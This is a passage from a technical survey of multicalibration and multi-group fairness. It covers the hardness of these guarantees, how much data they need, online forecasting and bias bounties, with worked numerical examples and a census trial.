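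The trick is to use the predictor's own errors as the labels. In his lecture notes, Kanade (2026), in *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction*, gives a short proof for multiaccuracy. Let each person's label average out to the true rate minus the prediction. If the predictor is wrong about some group, that group's rule correlates with the labels, so the learner returns a rule h with a correlation of at least τ. Now add τ · h(x) to every prediction. The squared error changes by at most

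−2τ · τ + τ² = −τ²,

so after at most 1/τ² rounds the learner must come back empty-handed, which means that no group in the family has a clear error left.

In the four-cell example, the rule for group A has a correlation of 0.12 with the errors. Adding 0.12 for members of A and subtracting 0.12 for everyone else gives predictions of 0.62 and 0.38. The squared error drops by exactly 0.12², from 0.036 to 0.0216. For multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do the same one bin at a time, with the labels set to zero for everyone outside the bin.

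They also prove the converse, that any method for producing multicalibrated predictors can be used for weak agnostic learning. Suppose that "yes" and "no" labels are equally common overall but "yes" is clearly more common in some group. A predictor that is calibrated within the group must give its members predictions that average well above one half. Because it is also calibrated on everyone together, the label is "yes" for about 70% of the people with a prediction of 0.7. So guessing "yes" above one half and "no" below it beats coin-flipping. If the group's rule has a correlation of 0.2 with the labels and α is 0.005, the guesses have a correlation of at least 0.03, so they are right at least 51.5% of the time, and weak learning requires only a small edge like this.

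The two tasks are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors, and agnostic learning is widely considered very hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are families of functions in which a short secret key selects each function, and no fast algorithm can tell its outputs from coin flips without the key. Suppose that every key defines a group, and that the outcome is 1 exactly for the members of one of these groups. A multicalibrated predictor has to give those members predictions near 1, even though the outcomes look random without the key and a prediction of 0.5 for everybody looks correct. A fast algorithm that found such a predictor could therefore tell the function's outputs from coin flips, which contradicts the assumptions.

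Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, for some constant t above zero, any algorithm that works for every family needs time at least on the order of the number of groups raised to the power t. The constant may be well below 1, so the result leaves open whether an algorithm could be faster than listing the groups, but it rules out a general method whose running time grows only with the logarithm of their number. Particular families or outcomes can still be easy. For example, if the true rates are simple enough to learn directly, the resulting predictor is multicalibrated for every family at once.

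### Whether multiaccuracy is any cheaper

Multiaccuracy, which is a weaker guarantee than multicalibration, seemed for a while to avoid the computational problem, because a single multiaccurate predictor can be useless for guessing labels. Kanade gives an example with three random bits, where the outcome is the majority of the bits and the groups depend only on the first two. A predictor that flips the third bit and then takes the majority has the right average in every group, but it guesses the outcome correctly only half the time. The simple rule "predict 1 if the first two bits are both 1" is correct three quarters of the time.

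*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) showed that some multiaccurate predictors provide no information about the outcome, no matter how their output is processed. But a predictor that is both multiaccurate and calibrated on the whole population yields agnostic learning.

In November 2026, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* that an algorithm for multiaccuracy is enough for agnostic learning if one can call it repeatedly. Each call uses the same population but alters the labels, so that the new predictor must be multiaccurate even among people for whom the average of the earlier predictions was similar. Combining all these predictors preserves the patterns that the family can detect and cancels the noise. To come within ε of the best rule, the method needs a number of calls proportional to 1/ε⁵, or about 100,000 for ε =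 0.1 before constants. That is too many for practical use, but the result matters because it rules out a fast algorithm for multiaccuracy on any family for which agnostic learning is intractable.

### What developers use instead

When the family of groups is small enough, developers list every group. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) do this in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* to correct a language model's confidence scores, with groups based on the question's topic and on features of the model's written reasoning. For larger families, developers have to use an ordinary learning method in place of the weak agnostic learner. Meta's system, covered in a later section, uses decision trees.

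Such substitutes usually work but come with no guarantee. For example, when groups are defined by whether a weighted sum of features passes a threshold, finding the rule of this kind that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Practitioners instead minimise something easier, such as the hinge loss, which penalises a rule in proportion to how far each point falls short of a set margin on the correct side of the boundary. As Kanade explains, a rule with a low hinge loss must also make few mistakes. But a few outliers far from the boundary can give every rule a high hinge loss, even when one rule classifies nearly everybody correctly. A search by hinge loss could then miss a badly treated group.

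Any patch the search finds is still worth correcting, because the gain depends only on the patch's mass and gap. But as with the audits for subgroup fairness, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no such patch exists. A model described as "multicalibrated for all linear rules" is usually multicalibrated only for the linear rules that the developers' regression could find, so developers should name the search method along with the family.

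Theorists have made the ideal version of this approach more efficient. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, assumes an *oracle*, a subroutine that takes a set of people with positive or negative weights and returns the group that best fits those weights. The algorithm calls the oracle on the order of d/ε⁶ times, where ε is the multicalibration error and d measures how rich the family of groups is. For linear rules on nine features, d is 10, so an error of 0.1 takes about 10 million calls before constants and logarithmic factors. Each group returned must score almost as high as the best possible one, which a heuristic cannot guarantee.

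Okoroafor also shows that checking somebody else's predictor can be harder than building a good one. A group's multicalibration error is the sum of the absolute gaps at all prediction values. To find the worst group, a regulator has to consider whether the prediction is too high or too low at each value. With 20 values, there are about a million combinations, and each requires a separate search.

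Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can estimate the error to within a small percentage for some families of groups, even if a single search is very fast. The regulator can still get an estimate within a factor of about 4.5, plus a small constant, with fewer than 80 searches. The builder has an easier job, because an algorithm that corrects patches can find one bad patch at a time without computing the total for the worst group.

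### Choosing patches by looking at the data

The errors so far have been measured on the whole population, but the algorithm has only a sample, and it picks the groups where the predictions look worst in that sample. Suppose 1,000 people have outcomes decided by fair coin flips. In a random group of 100 people, the observed rate will typically miss 50% by about 5 points, and the most extreme of 1,000 such groups will miss it by about 16. If the algorithm moves the prediction for that group from 0.5 to 0.66, the squared error falls by 0.1 × 0.16², or about 0.0026, in the sample but rises by the same amount in the population.

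When the list of patches is fixed in advance, enough data will make all the observed rates accurate at the same time, and the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of patches. This applies to multiaccuracy, because its patches are whole groups. Multicalibration's patches depend on the current predictions, so they are not fixed in advance. In the four-cell example, "members of B with a prediction of 0.65" became a patch only because the data had put the average for A at 0.65. A slightly different sample would have led to different patches, and the usual calculation does not cover patches that the sample helped to choose.

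The algorithm could use fresh data for every correction, but that would take a huge number of examples. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used *differential privacy* instead. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing any one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Researchers developed the idea to protect people whose data go into published statistics, but it also keeps the algorithm from fitting the quirks of the sample closely, because no single record has much influence. What the algorithm finds in the sample will therefore probably hold for new people too.

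The algorithm protects privacy by restricting how it uses the data. For each patch, it submits its current average prediction as a guess. If the guess is close to the observed rate, the only reply is that the guess is fine. Otherwise, the reply is an estimate of the rate with random noise added. Almost all replies are "fine", and these weaken privacy very little. The number of corrections limits the number of noisy estimates, and the squared-error argument already bounds the number of corrections.

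Differential privacy reduces the required sample size most when groups are small. If every correction uses fresh data, a simple analysis gives a sample size that grows as 1/μ⁶, where μ is again the mass of the smallest group. With differential privacy, it grows as 1/μ^(3/2). If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, this factor falls from a trillion to a thousand. Later algorithms need even less data.

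Roth also proves, without using privacy techniques, that the results carry over to new people. He counts all the predictors that the algorithm could produce. Each correction involves a group, an old prediction value and a new one. With 1,000 groups and ten bins, that makes about 100,000 options per correction, and with at most 400 corrections there are around 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible predictors. The natural logarithm of this number determines how much data is needed, and it is only about 4,600. The argument works only because the algorithm rounds its predictions to a fixed set of values, which limits how many predictors it could produce.

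### Biased records and missing features

All these theorems compare predictions with the rates in the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that unfair data is the most important fairness problem multicalibration does not address. They also accept Kilbertus and colleagues' criticism that no standard based only on predictions, outcomes and features can detect every form of discrimination, because such standards leave out what caused the outcomes.

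In the four-cell example, suppose the outcome is that a patient needs follow-up care, but the records include that need only if the patient reaches a clinic. Among people who are only in B, 40% need care, but half of those never reach a clinic, so the recorded rate is 20%. The algorithm starts with a prediction of 0.5 for these people, which is 10 points too high, and ends with 0.2, which is 20 points too low. Its measured error is zero because 0.2 matches the recorded rate. More data from the same clinics would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise, and adding groups to the family would not help either.

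Poor features cause a different failure, as with the lender who knows only where applicants live. If the records do not show who belongs to A or B, predicting 0.5 for everyone is multicalibrated, and the algorithm has nothing to correct. Even with the right features, there may be too few repayment records to tell apart the members of a community that rarely received loans in the past. A lender could fix that by collecting more records, but it would have to make some loans there first.

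## How much data the guarantee needs

A lender with unbiased records and all the right features still needs enough records. The *sample complexity* of a guarantee is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error with high probability, whatever the population looks like. A proof from April 2026 settled how this number grows for multicalibration when error is measured by adding up the worst group's gaps over all prediction values. Reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, while plain calibration on the whole population takes about 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 takes a million examples for multicalibration and ten thousand for plain calibration.

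Plain calibration takes little data because a predictor can achieve it by estimating one number, the average outcome, and giving that number to everyone. With 10,000 yes/no outcomes, the estimate is typically off by half a percentage point or less.

Groups can force a predictor to use many different values. Suppose a learner has a million examples and rounds its predictions to whole percentages. Rounding introduces an error of up to half a point. Each of the 100 or so values covers about 10,000 examples, so chance adds roughly another half point. Using fewer values increases the rounding error, while using more increases the error from chance because each value covers fewer examples. For n examples, the best balance is about n^(1/3) values, which gives an error of about 1/n^(1/3), so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ examples. It was harder to prove that no learner can improve on this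 rate.

### A staircase of hidden rates

The proof uses an artificial population made up of m equally common types of people, arranged in order. Their true rates rise like a staircase, and the types come in pairs. The first type in each pair has a known rate. The second has either the same rate or a slightly higher one, depending on a hidden bit. Here is a small version with eight types and a step of one percentage point:

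| Type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit | | 1 | | 0 | | 0 | | 1 |
| True rate | 30% | 31% | 34% | 34% | 38% | 38% | 42% | 43% |

The learner is given the staircase's construction but not the bits. If it only had to be calibrated overall, it could predict the average for everybody without using the bits. The group family has to rule out this constant prediction.

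Because the rates never fall, any prediction splits the types at a single cut-off. A prediction of 35% is too high for types 1 to 4 and too low for types 5 to 8. These errors can cancel in a group that contains people from both sides of the cut-off, but not in a group that contains only types 1 to 4. But the cut-off moves with the prediction (for 40% it comes after type 6), while the multicalibration error is measured on one group at a time. If every cut-off had its own group, each group might show only a small part of the total error.

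The proof avoids this with a small family of groups that can approximate every cut-off. It divides the types into blocks of one, then separately into blocks of two, blocks of four and so on. Any opening stretch of the staircase is then a union of blocks with at most one of each length. For example, the first six types are a block of four and a block of two. For each length, the family has a modest number of groups that each contain some of the blocks, chosen so that any two blocks have almost uncorrelated patterns of membership. Adding and subtracting these groups with suitable weights approximately reproduces any cut-off. The family has only about (log m)⁴ groups. Because the same groups are used for every cut-off, the average distance between the predictions and the true rates is at most 6(1 + log₂ m) times the multicalibration error.

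A learner with a small enough multicalibration error must therefore have found the staircase. The proof uses only bit patterns that differ from each other in at least an eighth of their positions. An accurate predictor is therefore closer to the true staircase than to any other candidate, which is enough to recover the hidden bits.

To learn the bits, the learner must tell apart rates as close as 30% and 31%, which takes on the order of 10,000 people of each type. With 100 equally common types, that comes to about a million examples. In general, the steps are about 1/m high, so each of the m types needs about m² people, for a total of about m³. Since m is about 1/ε, ignoring logarithms, the learner needs about 1/ε³ examples.

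Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, implies that any learner needs at least on the order of m³ examples, however much computing it has. The number of candidate staircases grows exponentially with m, so identifying the right one takes information proportional to m, and a single example supplies at most about 1/m².

The million examples at ε = 0.01 are an illustration, not a proven requirement. The proven minimum is a constant times 1/ε³ divided by the cube of ln(1/ε), and that cube is already about 98 at ε = 0.01. The constants in the construction, as written, also limit it to errors below about four millionths. The theorem does establish how fast the data requirement grows. Halving a very small error takes roughly eight times as much data, compared with four times for plain calibration. Real populations may also be easier than a staircase designed to be hard.

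### Why a few groups cost less

The higher rate disappears when the number of groups is fixed. Two overlapping groups divide the population into four cells, and k groups divide it into at most 2^k. A learner can estimate the average outcome in each cell and use it as the prediction, which takes about 2^k/ε² examples. Because k is fixed, 2^k is a constant, so the number of examples needed grows at the same rate as for plain calibration as ε shrinks.

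At an error of 0.01, this simple method needs about 640,000 examples for six groups and 1.28 million for seven. Beyond that point the general method needs fewer examples. The simple method loses its advantage on the staircase because the staircase's family of groups grows as the error ε shrinks. Growth as slow as a power of the logarithm of 1/ε is enough for the number of cells to eventually exceed 1/ε.

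### From 1/ε⁷ to 1/ε³

The 2018 algorithm's bound is proportional to 1/(α^5.5 · μ^1.5), where α is the error allowed within each group and μ is again the mass of the smallest group the guarantee covers. Any smaller group adds at most μ to the newer measure, so setting both α and μ to about ε gives 1/ε⁷, or 100 trillion examples at an error of 0.01. Okoroafor lists two later algorithms whose bounds convert to 1/ε⁸ and 1/ε¹⁰.

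The big improvement came from treating the sample as a stream. A forecaster goes through the examples one at a time. Before each one, it fixes a rule for making predictions about everyone, and after seeing the outcome, it adjusts the rule. At the end, it keeps all the rules and makes each prediction with one of them picked at random. Because each rule depends only on earlier examples, the next example is a fresh test of it, and the forecaster doesn't need to set aside new data for each correction.

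Gupta and colleagues used this approach in 2022, and their bound converts to a sample size on the order of 1/ε⁴. With a million examples and 100 prediction values, their analysis allows an error of about 0.001 at each value, or 0.1 in total. In 2025, Noarov and colleagues found a forecaster whose error at each value grows only with the square root of the number of people who receive it. If each of the 100 values goes to 10,000 people, each contributes an error of about 100 people, or 0.0001 of the sample, for a total of 0.01. This lowers the sample size to the order of 1/ε³, and the April proof showed that the exponent cannot be lower.

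These conversions are somewhat unfair to the older algorithms, which aimed at other measures of error. The choice of measure can also make a result look better than it is. If the error is measured by squaring the gaps, the requirement is only 1/ε^1.5 examples. But a gap of 0.01 everywhere then gives an error of 0.0001, which also takes a million examples to reach.

### What the logarithm buys

The number of groups enters these bounds only through its logarithm. In the sharpest version, by Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, the requirement is about

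( 1/ε + ln |G| ) / ε²,

where |G| is the number of groups. Twenty yes/no traits give 77,520 groups defined by four traits, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11. At an error of 0.01, the formula gives (100 + 11) × 10,000, or about 1.11 million examples. All those groups add only a tenth to the bill.

The logarithm appears because each example provides evidence about every group it belongs to. Adding groups makes it more likely that one will look miscalibrated by accident, but the probability of a large accidental error falls exponentially with the amount of data, so a modest increase in data offsets a huge increase in groups. Sorting people by all twenty traits would instead create 1,048,576 separate cells, and estimating each of them as in the simple method would take about ten billion examples.

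This saving assumes that the learner can enumerate the groups, in which case it needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples, where d again measures the richness of the family. If the learner can reach the groups only through the oracle described earlier, Okoroafor's algorithm needs about d/ε³. For d = 100 and an error of 0.01, the learner needs about two million examples if it can enumerate the groups and about 100 million if it can't.

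Some of this extra data is unavoidable when d is at least about 1/ε. Okoroafor constructs families in which a few groups would reveal the hidden rates, but mixes them with exponentially many random decoys. For every query the learner makes, some decoy fits at least as well, so the oracle never returns a revealing group. For smaller d, such as linear rules on nine features, nobody has shown that the learner needs this extra data.

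Checking a finished predictor also takes data. Okoroafor shows that about (d + m)/ε² examples are enough to estimate its multicalibration error to within ε, where m is now the number of values the predictor uses. For 20 values and d = 10, around 300,000 examples would be enough for a regulator to measure the error to within 0.01. A predictor with few values therefore takes fewer examples to check, and it is also easier to read, but the computing problem described earlier remains.

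### What small groups still cost

If the family includes every group that fixes any number of the twenty traits, it has about 3.5 billion groups, and the formula's requirement rises only to 1.22 million examples. But many of these groups contain about one person in a million, so a sample of that size will typically include at most two people from each, which is too few for any algorithm to learn much about the group.

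The formula limits an error weighted by group mass, so keeping the average gap within a group below α requires an overall error of at most α times the group's mass. The table shows the results for a gap of 0.1, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives the size of a sample that contains 100 members of the group, roughly the number needed to measure the group's average outcome to within 0.1.

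| Group mass | Overall error required | Examples at 1/ε³ | Examples by the 2018 bound | Sample with 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 million | 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 1 billion | 320 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 100,000 |

For small groups, the 2018 bound is better than the one with the optimal exponent, because its analysis measures error within each group from the start. The true requirement lies between the last column and the smaller of the two before it, which is a wide range. Even the last column grows in inverse proportion to group size, however many groups the family contains.

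Anyone who cares about a small group should therefore plan around the number of its members in the data. If a group makes up 0.1% of a million records, a developer has about 1,000 people to learn from. That is enough to estimate their average outcome to within a couple of percentage points. If the predictor spreads them over 20 different values, there are only 50 people per value on average, and the estimate for each value is much less precise.

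### Identical people with different scores

Like the game for subgroup fairness, the stream method produces a predictor that picks one of its many rules at random each time, so identical people can get different scores. Noarov and Roth say this also complicates audits and any later decisions based on the scores. Until June 2026, the best known method without this randomness needed about 1/ε⁶ examples for an error of ε, or about a trillion for an error of 0.01.

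Flipping the coins once during training and keeping the results does not always fix this, as a small example from Noarov and Roth shows. Half the population is of type A and never has the outcome, and the other half is of type B and always does. For type A, the predictor outputs 1/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise outputs 2/3. For type B, it does the reverse. This predictor is perfectly calibrated. For example, among the people given a prediction of 1/3, two thirds are of type A and one third of type B, so a third of them have the outcome.

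If the coin flips are fixed, everyone of the same type gets the same number. If both types get 1/3, the prediction is off by 1/6, because half of these people have the outcome. If A gets 1/3 and B gets 2/3, each prediction is off by 1/3. No choice brings the error below 1/6. Replacing the coin flips with their average is even worse, because A gets 4/9 and B gets 5/9, and both predictions are off by 4/9.

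Shared records cause difficulty unless they are common enough for the learner to estimate their true rates directly. If every record were unique, the luck of the individual flips would average out. At an error of 0.01 and with about a million examples, a direct estimate requires a record shared by at least 1% of the population, while fixing the coins blindly is safe only for records shared by fewer than about one person in a million. Neither method works for the records in between.

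Noarov and Roth close this gap by restricting the prediction for a record more tightly the more often the record appears. Their learner uses part of the data to compute a confidence interval for the true rate behind each record, and the interval narrows as the record appears more often. The forecaster may only predict values in or near that interval. The more people share a record, the less the coins can change their prediction, so fixing the coins does little harm. In the example, the intervals would keep the prediction for A near 0 and the prediction for B near 1. Records missing from the learner's data are grouped into small cells, and each cell gets one fixed draw.

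The resulting predictor gives people with identical records the same score and needs no more data than the random version, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The exact score of a person with a rare record may still depend partly on a random choice, made once during training. Noarov and Roth also show how to remove the randomness from training, so that the same data always produce the same predictor.

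### When the data arrive in sequence

So far the examples have been independent draws from one fixed population. When a system forecasts for users as they arrive, the population may change, perhaps in response to the forecasts. In this setting, researchers let an adversary choose the sequence of examples and measure the total error over T rounds. The stream methods already work here, with a total error of about T^(2/3). The average error is then about 1/T^(1/3), so it takes about a million rounds to reach 0.01, as before.

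*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) showed that no forecaster can do fundamentally better. This was not obvious, because in plain calibration a forecaster can use new errors to cancel old ones. For example, if it has rained on too few of the days with a 60% forecast, a forecaster who knows that tomorrow's chance of rain is 70% can still say 60%, because rain tomorrow would bring the record closer to 60%. Dagan and colleagues showed in 2025 that such cancellations can push the total error for plain calibration slightly below T^(2/3). The best proven lower bound is about T^0.544, so the exact rate for plain calibration is still unknown.

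The January proof makes the trick useless by grouping rounds according to whether the forecast is well above the true rate, well below it, or close to it. Forecasting 60% on a day when the true rate is 70% puts that day in the "well below" group, where the expected errors all have the same sign and so can't cancel.

The forecaster could avoid this by always predicting the true rate, but outcomes would still differ from its forecasts by chance. Suppose the true rate cycles through 100 values over a million rounds. Each value comes up 10,000 times, and the number of positive outcomes in those rounds typically differs from the expected number by about 50. Across all 100 values, these differences add up to about 5,000, or 0.5% of the rounds, which is in line with T^(2/3) apart from the constant.

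These three groups depend on the forecast as well as on the person, unlike groups in the usual definition. A fixed number of ordinary groups again doesn't make the problem harder, because a developer can run a separate forecaster for each cell. But about (log T)³ ordinary groups are enough to force the T^(2/3) rate, up to logarithmic factors. Multicalibration therefore needs about as much data on a hostile sequence as on a fixed population. A developer who sees outcomes promptly loses little by choosing a method that also works when the users change.

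### Predicting more than a rate

Some decisions need more than one number. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital planning its beds, which needs to know each patient's expected length of stay, how much the stay might vary, and whether there is a risk of a very long one. Two groups of patients can have the same average and variance even though, in only one of them, most patients go home on time and a few stay for weeks. The groups differ in *skewness*, which measures how lopsided a distribution is.

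The variance has to be predicted together with the mean. Suppose one patient always stays for one day and another always stays for two. Each has a variance of zero, so a correct predictor of variance predicts zero for both. But when the two patients are pooled because they received the same prediction, the variance of their stays is 1/4. If the family contains each patient as a group, as well as everyone together, no predictor of variance alone can be multicalibrated. Predicting the mean as well solves the problem, because the two patients then receive different pairs of predictions and are no longer pooled.

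This makes the data requirement grow quickly. For k linked quantities, Lu and colleagues prove that the number of people needed grows as 1/ε^(k+2), up to logarithmic factors and under some regularity conditions. Roughly, a resolution of ε for each quantity gives (1/ε)^k possible combinations of predictions, and each combination needs about 1/ε² people, so the total is about 1/ε^(k+2).

| Predicted quantities | Rate | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.01 |
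|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Mean and average distance from it | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Mean, variance and skewness | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 | 10 billion |

The middle rate also applies to a quantile together with the average outcome beyond it, such as the length of stay that 5% of patients exceed and the average stay among those patients. If the hospital mainly wants to avoid running out of beds, this pair may be more useful than the mean, variance and skewness. At an error of 0.01, it also needs only a hundredth as much data.

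## Bias bounties: repairing a model for groups reported after deployment

All the methods so far require the family of groups to be chosen before training. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a way to add groups to a model already in use. A *bias bounty* pays outsiders who find groups for which a model performs badly, much as software companies' bug bounties pay outsiders who find security flaws. Twitter ran one in 2021 for its image-cropping tool, and judges scored the written reports. In the 2022 proposal, a program checks each report and repairs the model automatically, so a bounty could run for years and handle very many reports.

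A submission consists of a rule g that picks out the group and a model h that does better on it than the current model f. The developer can use g to test the claim on new people, whereas someone who sent only examples could pick cases where f happened to make mistakes. The model h shows that improvement is possible. Without it, people could claim bounties for groups such as blurry photographs, which no model does well on.

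The developer tests the submission on *held-out data*, meaning records that nobody used for training. Let Δ be the fall in average loss on the group when h replaces f, where the loss might be the error rate. If the group's mass times Δ is large enough, the developer accepts the submission and updates the model:

new model(x) = h(x) if g(x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise.

Predictions for people outside the group stay the same, so the overall loss falls by exactly the group's mass times Δ. This kind of fairness does not reduce accuracy, as requiring equal error rates does, because the model can grow with each repair. After several updates, the model is a list of groups, newest first, and each person gets the prediction attached to the first group on the list that they belong to.

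### Protecting earlier groups

A repair for one group can damage another that overlaps with it. Suppose groups A and B divide the population into four cells, with these error rates:

| Cell | Mass | Start | After A's repair | After B's repair | After restoring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.2 | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B only | 0.2 | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 0.2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
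| Neither | 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone | 1 | 22% | 14% | 11% | 9% |

The model submitted for B lowers B's average error from 20% to 12.5%, so the developer accepts it. But it is worse than the previous model for people who are in both A and B, which raises A's average error from 10% to 15%. To fix this, the developer's program submits its own repair, pairing group A with the version of the model from before B's repair. The resulting model uses that older version for everyone in A and the new one for the rest of B. It needs only a pointer to an earlier place in the list, not a second copy of the older version.

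Restoring A could in turn harm another group, so after each update the program tests every reported group against every earlier version of the model, and it continues until no older version passes the test. The loss on each reported group then exceeds its lowest earlier level by at most ε divided by the group's share of the population, where ε is a tolerance the developer sets. With ε = 0.02, the margin is 5 percentage points for group A, which makes up 40% of the population. For a group that makes up 4%, the margin is 50 points, so the guarantee gives that group hardly any protection.

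A group gets no protection until someone successfully reports it. In an experiment on incomes in Oregon, the error for a group that combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders rose when the model incorporated repairs for young and middle-aged people. A developer could reduce this risk by including known groups in the checks from the start. The proof would still hold, because restoring an older version of the model for such a group must pass the same test as any other submission.

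### Why the repairs come to an end

The developer accepts a submission if its measured mass times Δ is at least 3ε/4. With enough held-out data, the measurement is off by at most ε/4, so each accepted submission lowers the true overall loss by at least ε/2. In the example, the loss starts at 22% and falls by at least one percentage point each time, so the developer can accept at most 22 submissions, including the program's own. For any loss between 0 and 1, the limit is 2/ε, or 100 here.

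This also limits the cost. If the developer pays $1,000 for each percentage point of overall error removed, the total cannot exceed $22,000. But the threshold excludes small groups. With ε = 0.02, a group that makes up less than 1.5% of the population can never get a repair, even if the current model is always wrong about its members and the submitted model is always right.

### Checking many submissions on the same records

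Reusing the held-out records carries the same risk as choosing patches by looking at the data, because submitters can adapt to the results until their models fit the quirks of these particular records. The proposal deals with this by replying only "accepted" or "rejected". A submission can then depend on the held-out data only through the earlier replies, and at most 2/ε of those are acceptances. For a million submissions and ε = 0.02, there are at most about 10⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences of replies, whereas unrestricted replies would allow a number with 300,000 digits. The data requirement depends on the logarithm of this count, and the proof gives

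held-out records needed = 65 · ln(2U/δ) / ε³,

where U is the number of submissions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For a million submissions and 95% confidence, this comes to about 140 million records. If the submitters had to fix all their submissions in advance, about 1.4 million would be enough. Doubling the number of submissions adds only 4%, so a long-running bounty costs little more than a short one, but even a short one needs far more data than most developers have.

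### As good as the best model for each group

When submissions stop succeeding, no participant can find a group and a model that does much better than the current model on that group. If an algorithm searches every pair from a group family G and a benchmark class H, the final model has the guarantee described in the first section, that its loss on each group is close to the best achievable in H. Rothblum and Yona call this *multi-group agnostic learning*. Their definition requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's loss is within ε of the best in H on every group with mass at least μ. The number of examples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/μ and the logarithms of the sizes of G and H.

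Whether one model can be the best for every group depends on the loss. If a group's loss is an average of separate losses for its members, as the error rate is, then a model that makes the best prediction for each person is also the best for every group. With other losses, different groups can need different predictions for the same person. Suppose a group's loss is its false positive rate plus its false negative rate. This loss is lowest when the model flags people whose chance of the outcome is above the group's average, because each false alarm adds less to the false positive rate when more members lack the outcome. Suppose also that some people with a 30% chance belong to both a group with an average of 10% and a group with an average of 50%. Flagging them lowers the first group's loss but raises the second's. If there are many such people, no model can be close to the best for both groups.

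Rothblum and Yona give an example in which the loss combines accuracy with *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should get similar predictions. Suppose 80% of people belong only to group A and lack the outcome. The other 20% have the outcome, and half of them belong to both A and B while the rest belong only to B. Everyone in A counts as alike. A group's loss is 0.9 times the chance that two random members who are alike get different predictions, plus 0.1 times the error rate. The benchmark class contains only "predict 0 for everyone", which is best for A with a loss of 0.011, and "predict 1 for everyone", which is best for B with a loss of 0. Predicting 0 for the people in both groups makes B's loss at least 0.05, and predicting 1 for them makes A's loss at least 0.089. No classifier can therefore meet the guarantee for both groups if the tolerance is below 0.05.

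They also work out which losses always allow one model to satisfy every group, assuming that each person has a single best prediction once their chance of the outcome is known. A loss allows this if and only if the best prediction for each person depends only on that person's features and chance of the outcome. Calibration error meets this condition, even though it is not an average over people, because the true probabilities are calibrated within every group. Bias bounties need the stricter condition that the loss is an average over people, since otherwise a repair that helps one group could raise the overall loss.

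### What this guarantee costs in data

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, independently proposed the same update rule, which they call Prepend, along with two other methods. The table ignores constants and logarithms. The last column is for a tolerance of ε = 0.1 within each group and a smallest group of 1%.

| Method | Examples | At ε = 0.1, μ = 0.01 |
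|---|---|---|
| Prepend | 1/(ε³μ²) | 10 million |
| Sleeping experts | 1/(ε²μ) | 10,000 |
| Majority vote, if each group has a perfect rule | 1/(εμ) | 1,000 |

The sleeping-experts method creates an "expert" for every pair of a group and a benchmark rule. An expert is awake only when the current person belongs to its group. The learner treats the sample as a stream, like the forecaster in the previous section. For each example, it picks an awake expert at random, giving more weight to those whose rules do better than the learner's own average. A sample of 10,000 contains about 100 members of the smallest group, which is roughly what a developer would need to train a model for that group alone. Covering all the other groups adds only a logarithmic factor.

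Identical people can again get different predictions, and the learner has to keep track of every pair of group and rule. A million groups and a million rules make a trillion pairs. Tosh and Hsu left open whether an efficient algorithm exists. Okoroafor (October 2026) showed in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* that a learner can avoid tracking every pair if it has an oracle that finds the best pair for weighted data. The number of oracle calls is polynomial, and the number of examples grows as 1/ε². But ε here limits the excess loss multiplied by the group's share of the population, so keeping the excess within 0.1 for a 1% group takes on the order of a million examples.

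The majority vote is much simpler. The learner fits a rule to each group, and each person gets the answer that most of their groups' rules give. This works if every group has a perfect rule, because each fitted rule is then right about every training example in its group. Without perfect rules it can fail, and Tosh and Hsu construct a case where some group's error is always more than 25 points above the best achievable.

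Perfect rules are rare, but *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker condition also reduces the requirement from 1/ε² to 1/ε. Roughly, any rule that is nearly the best for a group must make nearly the same predictions as the best rule. Groups that meet this condition get the faster rate and the others keep the slower one, and the method doesn't require knowing which groups meet it.

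### Trials on census data

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth first tested bias bounties on US census records, with tasks such as predicting who has a job. They started from a deliberately crude model and submitted eleven groups defined by race, sex or age, each with a decision tree trained on its members. Once the checker accepted a group's tree, the error for that group did not rise again, though they measured this on the same records that the checker used. The program often had to restore older versions of the model to keep error from rising for earlier groups. The order of submission also affected which trees the checker accepted. In New York, it accepted those for men and for women in one order and rejected them in another.

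In 2022 they also ran a trial with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams started with an error of 28.0%. Separate models for men and women cut this to 17.0%, and thirteen further repairs only lowered it to 16.7%. But some of the later repairs helped groups that few developers would have listed. For people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business, about 0.2% of the population, the error fell from 23% to 15%.

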